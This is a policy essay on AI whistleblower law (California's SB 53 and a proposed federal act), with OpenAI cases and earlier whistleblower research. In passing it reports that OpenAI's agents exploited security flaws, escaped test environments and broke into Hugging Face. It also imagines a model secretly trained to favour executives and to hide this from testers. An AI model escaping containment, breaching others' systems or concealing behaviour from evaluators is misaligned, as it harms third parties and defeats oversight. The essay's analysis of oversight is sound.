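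An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not be illegal. The law for government employees uses the same standard, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

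A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. The federal bill goes well beyond SB 53 on pay and private contracts, but it lacks SB 53's anonymous channel and its explicit provision for temporary court orders.

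Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but want to strengthen it. They object most to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. With this wording, an employee might have to prove both that a danger exists and that the company handled it badly. The company could cite any response, however superficial, to argue that the employee isn't protected. Deleting the phrase would be an easy fix.

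They also want explicit protection for equity. They cite median self-reported pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The bill provides for double back pay but doesn't say whether this includes shares the employee has not yet earned. A court might or might not include them, and they could be worth more than several years' salary.

The proposed federal act would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who makes a protected report, but it would not punish the company for writing an agreement that deters people from reporting. The SEC already has a rule against such agreements in finance, and Sayidali and colleagues report that one case led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would help employees who never find out that their agreements are unenforceable.

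The federal bill may not protect outside evaluators who test a company's models without being paid by it. It also leaves workers on visas at risk, since they could lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs. The bill omits violations of state law, so it may not protect someone who reports a breach of SB 53 unless the breach also involves a substantial and specific danger. It does not explicitly protect someone who refuses an illegal order, although California's section 1102.5 does. Gitau and colleagues would add all of these protections, as well as protection for going public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

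The objection to wider protection is that it could expose trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges this trade-off but argues that the federal bill protects more people than SB 53 while still safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. The bill lets workers disclose information only to officials, Congress and certain people inside the company, so the objection applies more strongly to the proposal to protect public disclosure.

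### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill has not become law. The law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI measure in August 2026, on non-consensual sexual images. No vote on the whistleblower bill had been reported by early December.

In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They described coverage of contractors as an addition in the new version, but the original bill already covered them. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that in the same month the Senate ordered a batch of amendments to the defence bill "to lie on the table", meaning senators had filed them but the Senate had not adopted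 them.

Senate Democrats then blocked the defence bill in July, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the full House's version with a Senate committee's. On 12 November, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a continuing dispute over the bill's contents. It is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment survived.

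A broader draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say that it follows best practice "to an extent" but has the same gaps on secrecy agreements, unpaid testers and equity. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the final wording overrode SB 53, California employees could lose the transparency rules that now make many reports possible, so the strength of the federal replacement matters a great deal.

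### If executives secretly trained a model to favour them

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco discovers that two executives have secretly had a model trained to favour them. The model gives users advice that helps the executives' businesses and political allies, and it hides this from the company's testers.

This is probably not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The engineer could argue that the model evades the control of its developer, since the developer is the whole company and not just two of its executives. The executives would reply that they run the company and that the model does what they want. Even if the engineer won that argument, biased advice would rarely create a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. The engineer's case would be stronger if the model controlled weapons or critical infrastructure.

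A breach of the transparency rules is more likely. If the company's published framework requires a review of every training run and the executives bypassed that review, the company has probably failed to follow its framework. If the company told the public that its tests had found no hidden behaviour relevant to catastrophic risk, and the executives knew otherwise, that statement may be materially misleading. But a vague framework could leave the engineer with nothing to report under SB 53, because the law does not directly ban secret loyalties. Section 1102.5 would still protect a report that the executives had broken some other law, such as one against fraud.

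Under the federal bill, the answer would depend on how people use the model. A secret loyalty in a model that helps the armed forces plan operations could easily be a substantial and specific danger to national security. A consumer chatbot that quietly promotes an executive's favourite candidate is a harder case, since damage to democracy is not on the bill's list. The words "failure to appropriately respond" also do not clearly describe executives who created the danger themselves. The engineer could argue that leaving the loyalty in place was a failure to respond, but a court would have to accept that reading. The loyalty would be a security vulnerability only if it came with a lapse that let someone acquire the model, such as the executives copying the model to a private server.

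Today the engineer would probably be safest reporting to California's Attorney General, and focusing on the broken framework rather than the executives' motives. Section 1102.5 would protect that report even if the engineer is not a covered employee, as long as the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The engineer could also report to a manager, but the manager may work for the people involved. A covered employee could use the anonymous channel. Its briefings would go to the other directors, and would exclude the two executives if the report accused them. A contractor with the same evidence would have much weaker protection. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers family members, and the EU's AI Office has its own reporting channel.

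The engineer might not be protected under SB 53 for going to Congress, because LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes its members. The federal bill names them explicitly. This difference would matter most if the executives had trained the model at the president's request, since the US Attorney General and the Secretary of Labor both serve under the president. Under the federal bill, the engineer could take the evidence to a member of Congress from the other party, and could sue for retaliation if the Secretary of Labor did not decide the complaint within 180 days.

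## What happened when insiders spoke, and what past cases suggest

OpenAI employees have faced the same choice about whom to tell as the invented engineer in that example. Months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They worried that the company could neither gauge how advanced the models were nor keep them secure. *The New York Times* saw the emails and reported on them in September, in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed, according to the extract in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before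 the Hugging Face incident*.

This warning reached people who could act on it but went no further. In *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the *Times*'s report that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and Sam Altman was not deeply involved. An anonymous hotline would probably not have helped, because the executives already knew about the concern and had a release date to meet.

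It is harder to say whether heeding the warning would have prevented the breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said on 29 October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the two employees, although a monitor built after a breach has an advantage in detecting it.

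The employees were warning about unsafe development. Nobody has suggested that the executives wanted their models to attack anyone, though a critic could call the hurry reckless. The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the breach and announced it before OpenAI disclosed its part, as Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers. If executives secretly trained a model to favour them, there might be no victim to notice, and the only warning could be an internal one that they dismissed.

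### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

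The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. They wrote that they did not believe they had "engaged with external parties outside the mandates of our jobs", and that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

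OpenAI replied on X the next day that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say what information they had mishandled.

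Each researcher gave a different account of what lay behind the decision:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak, who was a point of contact for the investigation, said that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything.
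- **Wang** reported having accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible, and having told the company within minutes.

Later, more specific reports said OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

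Using disappearing messages is weak evidence for either side, because both people leaking secrets and security workers who like privacy would want them. If the messages are gone, they cannot show whether the researchers leaked anything. The dispute is about who may discuss unsafe development with outsiders, and nobody involved has accused OpenAI's leaders of using AI for illegitimate ends.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

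A worker who claims retaliation has to show that the punishment was linked to their report. If the company says it punished the worker for breaching confidentiality, a single conversation can be both the report and the offence, so proving that it took place also helps the company's case. The company writes the rules on sensitive information, runs the investigation and holds most of the records. If the rules are broad, many employees will have broken one at some point. The best evidence that the company's stated reason is a pretext would be that colleagues did the same thing and kept their jobs, but usually only the company knows whether they did.

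Confidentiality also makes it hard for an honest company to defend itself in public. OpenAI may be unable to describe what leaked without leaking it further. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can discover a real breach and punish it more harshly because the people involved are inconvenient.

SB 53 sets a high standard of proof for employers, which helps the researchers on the question of motive only if their report is a protected disclosure. The law doesn't protect reports to private organisations such as METR and Redwood, so a court might never consider OpenAI's motives. The researchers would have a better claim if they could point to a danger they had reported to a manager. So far their main defence is that they were doing their jobs, which answers the charge of misconduct but doesn't legally make them whistleblowers.

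OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied dismissing him for his security concerns. An employee deciding whether to speak will probably notice the resemblance between the two disputes, though they don't establish that OpenAI uses confidentiality as a pretext.

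### Outside evaluators and Congress as recipients

Evaluators such as METR are attractive recipients for disclosures because they understand the evidence, and some employees already talk to them in the normal course of work. OpenAI itself cited assessments by METR and Redwood when members of Congress asked about the Hugging Face breach in August, according to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office. In September, Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Later, two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

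A company can invite an evaluator in and still punish an employee who tells the evaluator more than the company agreed to share, so these promises don't necessarily contradict the dismissals, although Koch thinks they do. Evaluators are also limited as a check on leaders, because they mostly see what the company lets them see and cannot order it to stop anything. Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). An employee who went around such a restriction by talking to the evaluator directly would have no protection under the federal bill either.

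Congress has responded mainly with letters. In July 2024, after employees warned that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, five senators asked the company for information, as *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI* recounts. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures. He called OpenAI's answer "insufficient", partly because the company had not released the logs he requested, according to Rep. Casar's office (2026).

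On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the three researchers, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted OpenAI to continue its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight is in place, and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

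Full answers would settle much of the dispute, but twenty members of the minority party cannot compel them. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They cited *The New York Times* for those warnings, so part of what Congress knew came from employees who had no permission to talk to the press.

### What thirty earlier cases suggest

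OpenAI's disputes are few and recent, so a wider set of cases gives a better idea of how whistleblowing tends to go. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields for each case, and gave a range where the evidence was incomplete.

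| What happened | Cases out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation | at least 27 |
| Moral reasons played a part | at least 26 |
| A grudge played a part | at least 10 |
| Money played a part | 8 |
| The first report went to someone inside | 15 |
| The last report went to someone outside | at least 25 |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 4 |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 17 to 20 |
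| The organisation unjustly dismissed the whistleblower | 6 to 9 |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 13 to 17 |

Most of these people had a reason to keep quiet. At least 14 faced social pressure, 13 feared retaliation and 12 doubted that anyone would act. Four received death threats. The wrongdoing was usually still going on, and when its end date was known, it typically lasted about three years.

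The sample contains only people who spoke successfully, and mostly famous ones, so it cannot show how many employees noticed wrongdoing and said nothing, or how likely a warning is to succeed. Nor can it show that a moral motive makes people speak, because silent colleagues may have had the same motive. The shift from inside to outside recipients partly reflects who gets onto the lists, since a company that quietly fixes a problem after an internal report rarely produces a famous whistleblower. Beri and Baker acknowledge most of these limits. They note that other research also finds a shift towards outside recipients, and they think their count of anonymous whistleblowers is probably too low, because anonymous people are less likely to become well known.

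Some of the cases are closer to misuse by leaders than anything OpenAI's employees have reported. Governments were responsible for the wrongdoing in 43% of the sample, and intelligence was the most common industry. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer and one of the 30, told *The New York Times* about the US government's warrantless wiretapping.

Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the private political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed that it had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters with political advertisements. He risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements and set off a series of federal inquiries, as Katyal writes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. His case shows that one insider can bring heavy scrutiny on powerful people, but he spoke in 2018, well after the 2016 election.

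### Do rewards and anonymity help?

Studies that start from a sample of frauds give a better estimate of how much employees contribute than studies that start from whistleblowers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

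The prospect of a reward is a plausible cause of this large difference, though health care differs from other industries in other ways. The study also leaves out undiscovered frauds, so the share of all fraud that employees reveal is unknown. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report, but that evidence conflicts on whether money weakens moral motives. Few of Beri and Baker's own 30 cases involved a financial motive, but only four of those whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

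Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to pay a percentage of any penalty that results from a tip. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and they suggest more for AI because whistleblowers may give up very lucrative careers. They add that penalties must be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. Current AI penalties are far too small for this to work. SB 53's highest fine is $1 million, so even a 30% reward would be $300,000, or about half a year's pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. A reward tied to a penalty also gives no incentive to report misuse by leaders that breaks no law.

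Anonymity costs less and could help more people, because it also protects those who report for moral reasons. Beri and Baker recommend letting people submit tips through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform, and protecting the office's systems against hackers. All four people in their sample who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it. The reported phone checks at OpenAI suggest that even if an office keeps an employee's name secret, the employer may still identify them by checking their phone.

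### The case against wide disclosure

The most serious objection is that a report can leak dangerous information. A description of how a model escaped its test environment might help someone repeat the escape, and a model's design is valuable to competitors and foreign governments. OpenAI has particular reason to worry about spying, because the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to the Free Press Journal. A company in that position might reasonably investigate private chats with outsiders even if it had no wish to silence anyone.

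This is a good argument against publishing technical evidence, but it is much weaker against giving that evidence to a government office with secure systems and staff who can handle secrets. Information also leaks from companies. 凤凰网 reported that independent researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, see the company's code and view users' chats, and that the researchers said OpenAI at first dismissed their reports. Still, a government office is a poor recipient if the government itself is misusing the AI, so employees would also need access to Congress.

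False alarms are another problem. The two employees who warned about monitoring turned out to have a point, and people remember warnings like that. Nobody has published a count of the warnings at AI companies that proved unfounded, and executives who delayed a release for every one of them might never release anything. Rewards could lead to more false alarms. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people.

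Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance unless they lead to penalties, so what matters is how well the office sorts them. They are right about penalties but understate the work involved. Critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips, or at least 500 tips per person each year, and AI tips would often need technical experts. Beri and Baker do call for generous staffing and funding. They would also have the office advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the rules. Good advice would spare both the office and the company some bad reports. It might also help people under great strain. In a study they cite of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half had stress-related health problems.

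OpenAI argues that employees damage trust when they pass on colleagues' conversations. Researchers who expect this may write less down, and executives may tell fewer people about their plans. That would hurt honest research and leave fewer employees who know enough to object to a bad plan. But fear of dismissal damages trust too, as the three researchers argued, and a company whose staff are afraid to talk to evaluators will learn about its mistakes later.

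Reporting in stages would partly answer each objection. An employee would normally start with a manager or an internal channel, go to a secure government office if nothing happened by a set date, and go public only if the office failed to act or the danger was imminent. Without deadlines, a company could stall while it released the model. Months passed between the two employees' emails and the Hugging Face breach, so an outside office would have had time to ask questions.

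Reporting a concern internally first makes sense when the problem is a rushed test or a careless team. If the complaint is about the chief executive, an internal report gives that person warning and time to restrict access or delete records. Employees who suspect misuse by leaders should therefore be free to skip internal reporting, as half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied did.
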